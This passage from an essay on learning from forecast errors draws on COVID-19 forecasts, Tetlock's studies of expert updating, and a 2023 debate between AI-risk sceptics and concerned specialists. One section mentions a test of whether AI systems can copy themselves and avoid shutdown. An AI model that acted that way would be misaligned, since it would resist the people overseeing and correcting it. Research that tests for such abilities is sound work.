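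Studies disagree on whether combining models improved COVID-19 case forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* scored about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams and found that combinations of models beat the individual ones. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found no such advantage, and about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. The first study scored the stated ranges as well as the central forecasts, while the second measured only the error in the central forecasts, so combining models may help more with stating uncertainty than with making the central forecast accurate. Combining models doesn't help much when they all miss the same change in trend. In the growth phases of three large waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

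### A prior that moved too slowly

A forecaster can start from a sensible base rate and still go wrong by moving away from it too slowly. Suppose they start with a 5% chance of a disaster, and each week brings new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. After three weeks they should be at 59%. If they treat each ratio as 1.7, which is about half as strong on a logarithmic scale, they will be at only 21%.

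In a review published during the pandemic's first year, biosecurity specialist David Manheim blamed his own late warning about COVID-19 on priors that were too strong. He had written about influenza pandemics in his dissertation and had warned that governments might respond too slowly to a new disease, yet he did not say clearly that many Americans would die until early March 2020. He had also relied on other people who were late. Good Judgment's forecasts were far too optimistic, and so were many of the disease experts he followed. He trusted the CDC because he had discussed its pandemic plans with senior staff a few years earlier, although he had been warning that the administration was damaging government agencies.

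His review is unusually specific. For example, he admitted that he had first opposed border closures as harmful and ineffective, and later defended himself by saying they had been politically impossible. The second argument may be right, but it was not his reason at the time. Elsewhere, he remembered his record as better than it was. He wrote that he had said in January that people should be very concerned, but the message he linked to was mostly about the danger of crying wolf. Forecasters who review their own mistakes need to check their original wording.

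Manheim decided to be more sceptical of all his sources and to keep several possibilities open, but he didn't know how to fix the slowness. Staying near the base rate is usually right, and following every outbreak closely takes a lot of effort. He agreed with a reader who replied that somebody has to do that work, so a forecaster must either do it, accept the base rate, or find someone who is doing it.

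A forecaster can use a dated list of their probabilities to test whether they update too slowly, whereas "be more sceptical" is too vague to test. If they are using evidence fully, an upward revision doesn't, on average, predict the direction of the next one. If upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, the forecaster is updating too slowly.

### A condition that changed

Some forecasts fail because governments or the public do something the forecaster didn't expect. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) concluded that COVID-19 models forecast less accurately when governments kept changing their rules in ways nobody could predict.

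The policy journalist Matthew Yglesias describes his errors in Slow Boring's *What I got wrong about Covid*. In February 2020 he correctly expected the virus to spread worldwide, but he thought governments would do almost nothing until hospitals were overwhelmed. He stocked up on food and medicine but still travelled to New York and held a birthday party for his son in early March. Governments then did far more than he had expected. By late April he had overcorrected and was calling for the United States to suppress the virus completely, as Taiwan had. He considers this his worst call of the year, because Americans would never have accepted the necessary enforcement. Later he overestimated how well vaccines would stop transmission, partly because he wanted them to end restrictions.

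Yglesias now thinks the country should have kept to its early plan of slowing the spread enough to protect hospitals. Nobody can test that view directly, because the country didn't follow the plan. He has changed his mind about policy, but he doesn't say how he would forecast differently. He could address his first two errors by first estimating the chance that a government will adopt a policy and keep to it, and then working out what the policy would do. He could score those estimates against what the government did.

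The condition also has to be specific. In April 2020, a Massachusetts General Hospital model projected over 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month if the state lifted restrictions, even gradually. The state reopened, and 896 people died. Reopening officially met the condition, but if people stayed cautious afterward, the situation wasn't the one in the model. Restaurants in Sweden lost many customers even without a lockdown. A forecast that depends on how much people mix should specify a level of mixing, which forecasters can check with phone or travel data.

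### Bad luck

A forecaster may also find nothing wrong. The disease modellers who underestimated US cases sixfold in March 2020 could hardly have known how fast New York would expand its testing, but wider ranges would have allowed for such a surprise.

Someone who blames an error on bad luck is also predicting that their existing method will work from now on. If they make another 40 unrelated claims at 95% confidence, they should get about two wrong. Six or more errors would be strong evidence that the original error wasn't bad luck.

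### Why epidemic forecasts failed as a group

Ioannidis and colleagues looked for causes across the whole field. They listed 13, with a repair for each where they could think of one.

| Cause | Explanation or example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data on the disease | Early estimates of its spread and death rate were too high | Correct them as evidence arrives |
| Poor data on outcomes | Sources disagreed on daily deaths | Spend more on collecting and cleaning data |
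| Wrong assumptions | Everyone equally likely to infect everyone else | More realistic models, adjusted continually |
| Sensitivity | Small errors grow exponentially | None; admit greater uncertainty |
| Missing medical detail | Deaths counted without regard to age or illness | Count years of healthy life lost |
| Weak evidence on restrictions | Data from 43 US cities in 1918 | Don't assume large benefits |
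| Secrecy | Modellers did not disclose their methods | Publish data and code |
| Coding errors | Complicated programs | Share and check the code |
| Chance variation between runs | Too few runs of a model | Share code and check that results are stable |
| Narrow aims | Only COVID-19 deaths or hospital beds | Include other harms |
| Missing expertise | Modellers from remote fields | Mixed teams |
| Groupthink | Inputs chosen to fit expectations | Hard to prevent; trust results less |
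| Selective reporting | Extreme forecasts get more attention | Hard to prevent; discount extreme forecasts |

Their strongest evidence comes from a study that all three wrote with Chin and other colleagues, which tested four models of daily deaths in New York. Only 10.2% of the forecasts were within 10% of the actual death count. One model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, influenced decisions at the White House. In its first week, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside its predicted ranges, when only 5% should have. It also badly overestimated the need for intensive-care beds in late March. Expecting hospitals to overflow, New York discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes.

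The wider list of failures is less convincing, because Ioannidis and colleagues picked the examples after seeing most of the results, and nearly all were forecasts that had been too high. One of the listed forecasts later came true. On 10 June Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. They counted this as a failure because daily deaths had since fallen below the 800 to 1,000 he mentioned, but deaths rose again and the total passed 200,000 in September.

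Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, thought the whole exercise was misguided. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that a single number is nearly useless for something like a pandemic's death toll, so both the forecasters and the critics who scored them were wrong. Most pandemics kill relatively few people and a handful kill enormous numbers. Taleb and colleagues estimate that these rare giants dominate so heavily that the average of past tolls never settles, however many cases one collects. (A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, so a true average exists, but the historical record is far too short to reveal it.)

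A small error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the total. If deaths grow continuously at 15% a day for 60 days, they multiply by about 8,100. At 20% they multiply by about 163,000, and at 10% by about 400. Someone who thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely should therefore expect an average multiple of about 82,000, ten times the multiple at 15%. Real epidemics slow down long before that, but while growth continues, uncertainty about the rate raises the expected number of deaths.

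Ioannidis and colleagues replied that no serious modeller would rely on a single number for such a lopsided quantity, and that modellers should forecast the whole range of outcomes. They also objected to the 72 historical epidemics behind Taleb's estimate, since people mostly record the outbreaks that kill many. Taleb and colleagues answered that they were studying only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random samples of 30 from the 72 gave similar results. Taleb's argument is stronger on how extreme the worst epidemics can be, because adding small outbreaks would barely change the pattern among the largest. But estimating how likely a newly detected outbreak is to become a catastrophe requires counting the small ones too.

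Taleb and Ioannidis disagree mainly about what forecasts are for. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes Ioannidis as seeing forecasts as necessary but unreliable, and Taleb as refusing to base decisions on single-number forecasts. Taleb would act early against anything that spreads and could be ruinous, starting with cheap measures such as masks and border checks. Ioannidis asks how unlikely a disaster has to be, and how expensive the preparation, before we stop preparing for it. Taleb's rule gives no clear answer for expensive measures, which were the ones people were arguing about.

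Taleb and colleagues also argue that a forecast that changes people's behaviour can't fairly be judged by its accuracy. Their example is a June 2020 warning from Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease expert, that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read this as what could happen if nobody acted. That is reasonable when a warning states its condition clearly, but a forecaster who adds the condition only after the forecast fails has made it impossible to get wrong.

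Their case against single-number forecasts is sound, and it applies to Epstein's forecast of 500 deaths as much as to the models that were too high. It is weaker against forecasts that give a full range. McAndrew and Reich's pooled ranges for US deaths, for example, contained the outcome every time. Taleb and colleagues accept that the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether deaths will pass 100,000, but they object that the answer leaves out whether the toll will be 200,000 or 20 million. A forecaster can cover much of that gap by giving separate probabilities that deaths will pass 100,000, a million and 10 million.

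## Check that the update is neither too small nor too large

A forecaster who has found why a prediction was wrong still has to decide how much to change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the amount, but only if they said beforehand how probable the outcome was under their own view and under a rival view. Few people do this unprompted. Philip Tetlock had political experts do it, so he could compare how much the experts should have changed their minds with how much they did.

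### Experts who lost their bets

Tetlock's study ran for almost twenty years, and he published the results in a 2005 book. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. For each question, they divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. To test their updating, Tetlock also asked how likely each outcome would be if a rival view were correct, and how sure they were of their own view. He called these answers reputational bets.

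Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that implies a government has a 20% chance of falling, and 20% confident in a rival theory that implies an 80% chance. If the government falls, the expert's confidence in the first theory should drop to 50%, because the outcome was four times as probable under the rival theory, which cancels the original 4-to-1 odds.

Tetlock sorted the experts into Isaiah Berlin's hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. When their forecasts were wrong, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19%, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* and Jason Collins's blog. In the example, the fox would end up 62% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 74%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

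Hedgehogs made 80% of the required update after a correct forecast, more than they made after a wrong one. Overstated probabilities don't explain the difference. LeCompte reports that experts tended to set their probabilities as if they were certainly right and their rivals plainly wrong. If that exaggerated the required update, a smaller one might have been sensible, but equally so after a correct forecast. Foxes made 60% of the required update after a correct forecast, almost the same as after a wrong one, so they were slow to update in either direction.

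Hedgehogs' uneven updating makes them more confident over time, even when their successes and failures balance. Suppose the expert in the example later has a success that is as informative as the miss. The two should cancel out and leave the expert 80% sure again, but the fox would end at 77% and the hedgehog at 88%.

Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which can hide the need to update. They remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were.

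A 1999 paper by Tetlock found similar habits among foreign policy experts. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which he asked them how they would react if a research team announced new evidence, and randomly varied which side the evidence favoured. They were sceptical only when it went against their views. He had also been collecting their predictions since the 1980s. In 1988, for example, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Overall, experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Yet those with the most reason to be surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those with the least.

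Bet On It suggests that the experts would have been more modest with money at stake. Its evidence is an experiment by the economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, in which people chose between winning $10 if they scored in the top half on a vocabulary test and having a 50% chance of winning $10. People were overconfident when the words were easy and underconfident when they were unfamiliar, and the difference was much clearer with real money than with imagined money. Real money therefore made people respond more to the test's difficulty, but it did not make them well calibrated. The experiment measured confidence before a result, so it is only weak evidence about how people would update after one.

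In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose a different incentive. Rival schools of thought would negotiate their reputational bets in advance, and public scorecards would reward the schools that honoured them.

### When an excuse is fair

LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts gave for their failed forecasts. Any of them can be true. A defence is sound to the extent that it shows the miss was about as probable under the forecaster's theory as under the rival one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so little or no update is warranted.

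| Defence | When it is fair | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed, for example because a condition did not hold | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand | Find the condition in the original wording |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock was about as likely on either theory | Ask whether the forecast would have come true without the shock |
| It nearly happened | Specific evidence shows that a small accident decided the outcome | Ask whether the forecaster's narrow successes were "almost wrong" |
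| It will still happen, only later | The theory gives a reason for the delay | Ask for a new deadline and a probability |
| Nobody can predict such things | The forecaster had stated low confidence | Look up the stated probability |
| It was the right mistake to make | The opposite error would have cost much more | Separate the advice from the probability |
| It was bad luck | The forecaster had allowed for a miss | Count the misses among all claims at that confidence |

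The defence that only the timing was wrong becomes weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of a theory under which a government has an 80% chance of falling within five years, while under the rival theory the chance is 20%. If the government survives, the forecaster's confidence should drop to 50%. The forecaster may reasonably ask for another five years with the same probabilities, but if the government survives those too, confidence should drop to 20%.

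Experts who had expected the Soviet Union to last used the near-miss defence, arguing that the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved it. If so, the experts who had predicted a collapse were almost wrong, but Bet On It reports that experts who got things right very rarely admitted they had nearly been wrong. A fair adjustment has to apply to both sides. Suppose one expert gave the Soviet Union a 90% chance of surviving, another gave it 10%, and the coup had a 30% chance of preserving it. If we score both forecasts against 0.3 instead of 0, the first expert's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.36 and the second's worsens from 0.01 to 0.04. The gap narrows, but the first expert still scores worse. Across Tetlock's whole study, partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses, but only implausibly large credit would have brought them level with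 the foxes.

Calling something the right mistake can justify an action but not an exaggerated probability. A doctor who orders a scan because of a 5% chance of cancer has made no mistake if the scan is clear, but would have made one by telling the patient that the chance was 90%.

A reader can also test any defence by asking whether the forecaster would accept it from an opponent. Hedgehogs often excused their own wrong predictions as near misses but rejected the same excuse from rivals.

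### Epstein's "stupid gaffe"

Richard Epstein called his forecast of 500 American deaths a gaffe, treating it as a slip that had no bearing on his theory. That excuse is fair if the forecaster's working shows that he meant another number, but Epstein's working led to about 500. US deaths passed his corrected figure of 5,000 within two weeks. Dorf on Law's *The Potentially Deadly Toll of a Law Professor's Libertarianism* (2020), written that March, accepted the admission as fair but correctly judged that the new figure was probably still too low by at least a factor of 100, which would mean 500,000 deaths or more.

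Epstein then asked people to judge his theory instead of his number. Daily Kos' *The crackpot whose scientific study informed the administration's do-nothing pandemic response* quotes him telling The New Yorker that the question was "whether I had the right model". That is reasonable if the theory has made other predictions that people can check, and Epstein's had. In mid-March he thought it "highly unlikely" that the number of cases would more than double or triple. Legal Planet compares this with the American count, which rose from 3,600 on 15 March to 850,000 in late April, about 80 times what tripling would have produced. Wider testing explains some of that increase, but not the rise in deaths over the same weeks, from 121 to 50,000 by Legal Planet's count.

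He had also said in advance that a continuing explosion of deaths would count against him. That happened, but he did not treat it as evidence against his theory. In a later interview with Vox, he gave the dominant model about a 1% chance of being true. He said his own model predicted something like a normal flu season, with 30,000 to 50,000 deaths, and called it "99 percent true". The US toll had reached the top of that range by 23 April. His forecast was now 60 to 100 times his original 500, but he was still almost certain of the theory that had produced it.

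Epstein defended the theory partly by disputing the official count, arguing that most of the people who died should be excluded because they had existing illnesses. Legal Planet found this strange coming from an expert on tort law, which deals with liability for harm. Lawyers in that field routinely treat something as a cause of death if the victim would have lived without it, even when other causes contributed. Epstein also compared COVID-19 with flu. Flu too kills many people who are already ill, so if he excludes such people from the COVID-19 toll, he has to exclude them from the flu toll as well.

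He also said that his estimates had been more accurate than early forecasts of millions of American deaths. The best known of those forecasts, from Imperial College, was conditional, and Imperial can fairly say that the condition did not hold. Epstein can't use the same defence because his estimates were unconditional.

### Levitt's "no regrets"

In a 2023 interview with Times Higher Education, Michael Levitt expressed regret for his July 2020 forecast for the United States, although the headline suggests that he admitted nothing. He did not regret challenging the scientific consensus. His concession was real but covered only one forecast. He described no change in his method and maintained that many of his calls had been correct.

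His totals for China were correct. He also cited as evidence the eight papers that he and John Ioannidis had had accepted in the previous year, but journals can accept sound papers from someone whose forecasts fail. A list of his right and wrong predictions, with dates, would be better evidence.

Levitt said his view of COVID-19 would prove "much closer to what actually happened" than Neil Ferguson's. Suppose we ignore Imperial's condition and compare Levitt's 170,000 and Imperial's 2.2 million with the 1.1 million Americans who died. Levitt's figure was too low by a factor of 6.5, and Imperial's was too high by a factor of two. In number of deaths, Levitt was slightly closer, at 930,000 too low against Imperial's 1.1 million too high. He wasn't much closer by either measure. Ignoring Imperial's condition also means the comparison fails the rival test.

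Levitt also said that early signs had pointed to COVID-19 raising the risk of death by about 5% to 6%, and that many victims had died only a month early. His own figures from late August 2020, five months into the American epidemic, put weekly deaths from all causes about 9% above normal, which suggests otherwise. If most victims had lost only a month of life, deaths would have fallen below normal soon after each peak, offsetting most of the extra deaths.

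His argument about costs was stronger. He said epidemiologists had done everything they could to avoid underestimating the toll, and that the resulting policies had cost the United States about $14 trillion. He did not accept that overestimating was the right mistake to make, and it is fair to ask whether the restrictions were worth their cost. But false reassurance also does harm, and he did not count that harm when he judged his own forecasts.

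### Moving too far

After an embarrassing miss, a forecaster may abandon a good method, and listeners may stop trusting a good forecaster. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of how forecasters revise their views. It covered 515 people who forecast world events in Tetlock's tournament between 2011 and 2015, and measured how often each person changed a forecast and by how much. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then down to 9% has made two changes, with an average size of 28 percentage points. To avoid crediting anyone for a lucky streak, the researchers measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half.

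The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. The table splits the forecasters at the median for each habit. The scores are on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2.

| Habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

The typical person made one change per question, of about 20 points. Superforecasters made about four, averaging 11 points.

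People who made small changes had mostly been closer to the truth from the start and had less to correct, so their accuracy is not a reason to hold back an update. People who frequently changed their forecasts were no more accurate at the start, but they improved more while the question was open. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it took some effort.

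Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones, so most had slightly underreacted. Another test compared how much forecasts moved to how uncertain they were at the start. Its results suggested that forecasts moved too much on average, and only the people who made small changes passed it. The two results can both be true if people overreacted to some news but still had not moved far enough by the end.

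These findings are about revising a forecast while the question is still open. They don't show that a forecaster should change a theory only slightly after a large miss. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large pieces, as it does in drug trials. Epstein's forecast of 500 deaths was too low by a factor of 100 within six weeks, so lowering his confidence by a few points would have been much too small an update.

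Open-minded people are prone to overestimating the probability of futures they imagine in detail. Tetlock asked experts to imagine how various futures might come about, an exercise that forecasters often recommend as a cure for narrow thinking. LeCompte reports that the experts then rated those futures as more likely, and that this happened more to foxes than to hedgehogs. Their probabilities for competing outcomes could add up to well over 100%. Limited evidence suggests that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. A forecaster who responds to a surprise by imagining many more surprises should therefore check that the probabilities of competing outcomes still add up to 100%.

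Listeners can overreact to an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even if it had forecast better than a person.

A listener deciding whether to drop an adviser has to compare the adviser's remaining reliability with that of whoever would take over. On the assumptions used earlier, the stranger who was wrong about a claim she made with 95% confidence still has a 77% chance of being right about her next such claim. A listener who is right about similar questions 60% of the time would do better to keep following her. Her error makes her judgement look worse than the listener's own, because listeners may never have counted their own errors.

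People who adjust an algorithm's forecasts also have to decide how much to change them. Atanasov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experts' small adjustments made statistical forecasts less accurate, while larger ones made them more accurate. They suggest that people understand their own past reasoning better than a model's, and that professionals may make small adjustments partly to look attentive. Someone who adjusts a model after every visible error can check whether the adjustments help by comparing the scores of the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts.

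### Estimates that barely move: a debate about AI risk

When a question will not resolve for decades, people can update only on arguments and early evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

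Some readers thought the participants had not engaged deeply enough with the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were specialists concerned about the risk. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and met opponents in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

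| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which evidence adds up, it shrank by only about 8%. The debate may have contributed even less. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to react. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

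Such small movements don't prove that anyone was stubborn. In Tetlock's reputational bets, an event had shown one side's forecast to be wrong, so he could calculate the required update. Here no such event had occurred, and most participants had probably already taken into account that other thoughtful people disagreed. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. They differed over how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust arguments with many steps. They were closer on longer-term risks. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

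Scientists who design studies jointly with their opponents also tend to change their minds only partly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said they had updated their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said people seldom change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Another thought the data had supported their team and the other side had been "slow to come around". Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the survey may make these collaborations look more persuasive than they are.

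Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants which events by 2030 would change their estimates, and by how much. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the concerned group less worried. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

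That change is small, but the participants committed to it in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a concerned person who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's estimate should fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 29.7%. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare the person's new estimate with the one they promised.

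## Decide whether the error carries over to other subjects

Richard Epstein's forecast of 500 American deaths is a good reason to doubt his next forecast about an epidemic. It is less clear whether readers should also doubt what he says about law, where he has spent his career. Similarly, if an epidemiologist badly underestimates a death toll, readers may wonder whether to believe the same person's estimate of how long patients stay infectious.

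Whether the error carries over depends on why the forecaster went wrong. A law professor who doesn't know how viruses evolve may still be an excellent lawyer, but one who gets carried away by his own theories probably does so in every subject. Readers usually see the error but not its cause, so they have to estimate how much to blame on ignorance of the subject and how much on poor judgment.

### Confident judgements outside one's field

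Epistemic trespassing means judging confidently in a field where one lacks the relevant training or evidence. The term comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, whose *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling. Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer. When medical studies found no such benefit, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

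Ballantyne objects to people answering another field's questions confidently when they lack its evidence, its skills, or both, though he doesn't mind them looking into those questions. He argues that anyone who realises they are in that position should become less confident unless they have a good defence, such as knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to add or that their own evidence already settles the matter. Both defences are rare when specialists still disagree. More often, people assume that their skills carry over to the other field.

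Experiments suggest that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In one, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, which appeared out of place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard this explained needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

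People also use skills where they don't apply. Researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. Michael Levitt may have made a similar mistake when he saw China's epidemic slow down and expected the same in countries where the virus had barely arrived.

Experts who venture outside their field seldom notice the gaps in their knowledge, because answering a question well and recognising a bad answer require largely the same knowledge. Epstein's theory that the deadliest strains would soon die out sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that COVID-19 patients infect others long before they die. Experts' success in their own field makes such gaps easier to miss, and they have no track record in the new field to correct their impression of competence.

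*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* describes many papers on medical questions by scientists from unrelated fields, and suggests that people who work with any kind of data may feel entitled to interpret pandemic data. This is an impression rather than a count, and it doesn't show how often those scientists were wrong.

Ballantyne suggests that trespassers learn the second field or work with someone who knows it. They can also make conditional claims. Epstein, for example, could have argued that the restrictions would be excessive if the death toll stayed low, and left epidemiologists to estimate the toll. Ballantyne doesn't say how much less confident a trespasser should become.

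### Problems that belong to no single field

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides where a field's boundaries lie. He points out that experts mostly certify one another, so a group can control a subject without knowing much about it. One of his examples is a school of macroeconomists whose models looked little like the real economy. Other economists debunked the models for years, but the school kept its influence until critics took their case to the public.

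Smith also thinks outsiders have better ideas. He cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. That is a good reason to consult outsiders when ideas are scarce, but a forecast has to be accurate, and a novel one can easily be wrong.

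Smith's best example from the pandemic is Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks when the CDC and the World Health Organization were advising against them. Both later changed their advice. Smith accepts that we have to weigh her success against the cranks who played down the virus. Her example shows that an outsider can be right, but we would need to count both the successes and the cranks to know how often to expect it.

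The ethicists Levy and Savulescu (2020) argue in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* that outsiders should defer to settled science, such as the evidence that vaccines work, and to epidemiologists on epidemiology. But deciding how to respond to a pandemic also takes economics, psychology and ethics. The models guiding British policy, for example, counted every life equally. Counting years of life instead could favour a different policy, because many of those who died were already ill or old. Epidemiologists have no special authority to choose between those methods.

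Epstein was therefore entitled to ask whether the restrictions did more good than harm. But his answer relied on a death toll, which is a matter of epidemiology, and he got that wrong. Epidemiologists can also trespass on other fields. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that an expert on how viruses evolve will typically be unable to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm.

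That paper also argues that laypeople come close to trespassing when they choose between rival experts, for example by judging whose financial interests are more compromising. Scored forecasts partly avoid this problem, because a layperson can compare a forecast of 500 deaths with the official count without understanding viruses.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose. But outsiders nearly always lack a feel for whose opinions to take seriously and how cautiously to disagree, which comes from long experience in a field.

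### The dispute over armchair epidemiology

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, argued against the amateurs in April 2020. In 80,000 Hours' *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an interview on a podcast popular with effective altruists, he first praised many in that community for recognising the danger before most other people, especially most non-experts. He then complained that several of them had worked out for themselves what was in most epidemiology textbooks.

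Two of those textbook points concern the death rate. Suppose 1,000 people have tested positive and 10 have died, which suggests a rate of 1%. If another 10 of them die later, the rate among those patients is 2%. But if testing has found only one in five infections, and none of the people it missed die, there are 20 deaths among 5,000 infections, a rate of 0.4%. An amateur who corrects only for the later deaths gets 2%, which is further from the truth than 1%.

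Lewis had similar doubts about cloth masks. People recommending them seldom mentioned a randomised trial in which health workers given cloth masks did worse than the comparison group. He admitted that the trial was hard to interpret, because many people in the comparison group wore medical masks. He wasn't sure that cloth masks were a bad idea, but he complained that their supporters hadn't checked. He also thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the community criticising them.

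Scott Aaronson drew the opposite lesson from his own mistake. On 4 February, a friend asked him about the virus, and he replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By the end of March, both of the friend's parents had COVID-19. Aaronson was responding to an article that urged people to leave epidemiology to official bodies, but he thought those bodies had failed. Many of the people he saw mocked as arrogant amateurs had been right, and he believed this was because they trusted their own reasoning instead of deferring.

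Epstein and Levitt had those qualities too. One of Aaronson's readers asked how many supposedly unreliable people had been wrong, since some guesses will always be right. Aaronson answered that contrarians who had been wrong deserved no extra trust, and perhaps less, but he didn't try to count them.

He also suggested multiplying the usual adjustment for being right or wrong by about 1,000 because the matter was so important. That is a mistake because the stakes don't change the likelihood ratio of one correct answer, though they are a reason to choose advisers carefully.

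Aaronson's position was more moderate than it sounded in his post. The two people he recommended most clearly, Scott Gottlieb and Michael Lin, were medical experts. He would rather trust one expert whose reasoning he could follow than a large organisation under political pressure.

Aaronson and Lewis were also judging different things. Aaronson was mainly concerned with who had raised the alarm, and Lewis with the quality of the detailed advice that followed. Someone could be right to raise the alarm in February and still give poor advice about masks in April. Lewis has since said that his general view is much the same, but that the pandemic isn't obviously good evidence for it because public-health specialists also made egregious mistakes.

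### Experts inside and outside their subjects

Lewis and Aaronson both relied on cases they remembered, whereas Philip Tetlock kept count in a twenty-year study of political experts. According to Jason Collins's summary, experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and those with more experience did no better. Knowing a subject increased their confidence more than their accuracy. They did better than undergraduates, but barely better than a rule that gave each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance.

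This counts against dismissing a forecast just because its author works in another field. It doesn't support Aaronson's side much either, since the experts forecast poorly in every field they tried.

Tetlock's result may not apply to epidemics. When his experts made forecasts outside their specialties, the questions were still about politics and economics, so they were much closer to the experts' own fields than virology is to law. Political events may also be so hard to predict that extra knowledge hardly helps. Infections follow better-understood rules, and British experts forecast the pandemic better than the public.

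Whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog did matter in Tetlock's study. People presumably keep that habit of mind when they change subjects, but other abilities may not carry over as well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasters in one domain don't necessarily do well in others.

### Dividing the blame

A reader can combine these findings by giving reliability a general part, which covers habits such as overconfidence, and a part specific to each field. Suppose a law professor says he is 95% sure of something about an epidemic, and he is wrong. Before the miss, the reader thought there was:

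- a 70% chance that he was reliable in both subjects
- a 20% chance that he was unreliable only about epidemics
- a 10% chance that he was unreliable about everything

As in the earlier calculation, reliable forecasters miss 5% of their 95% claims and unreliable ones miss 30%. After the miss, Bayes' rule changes the three chances to 28%, 48% and 24%.

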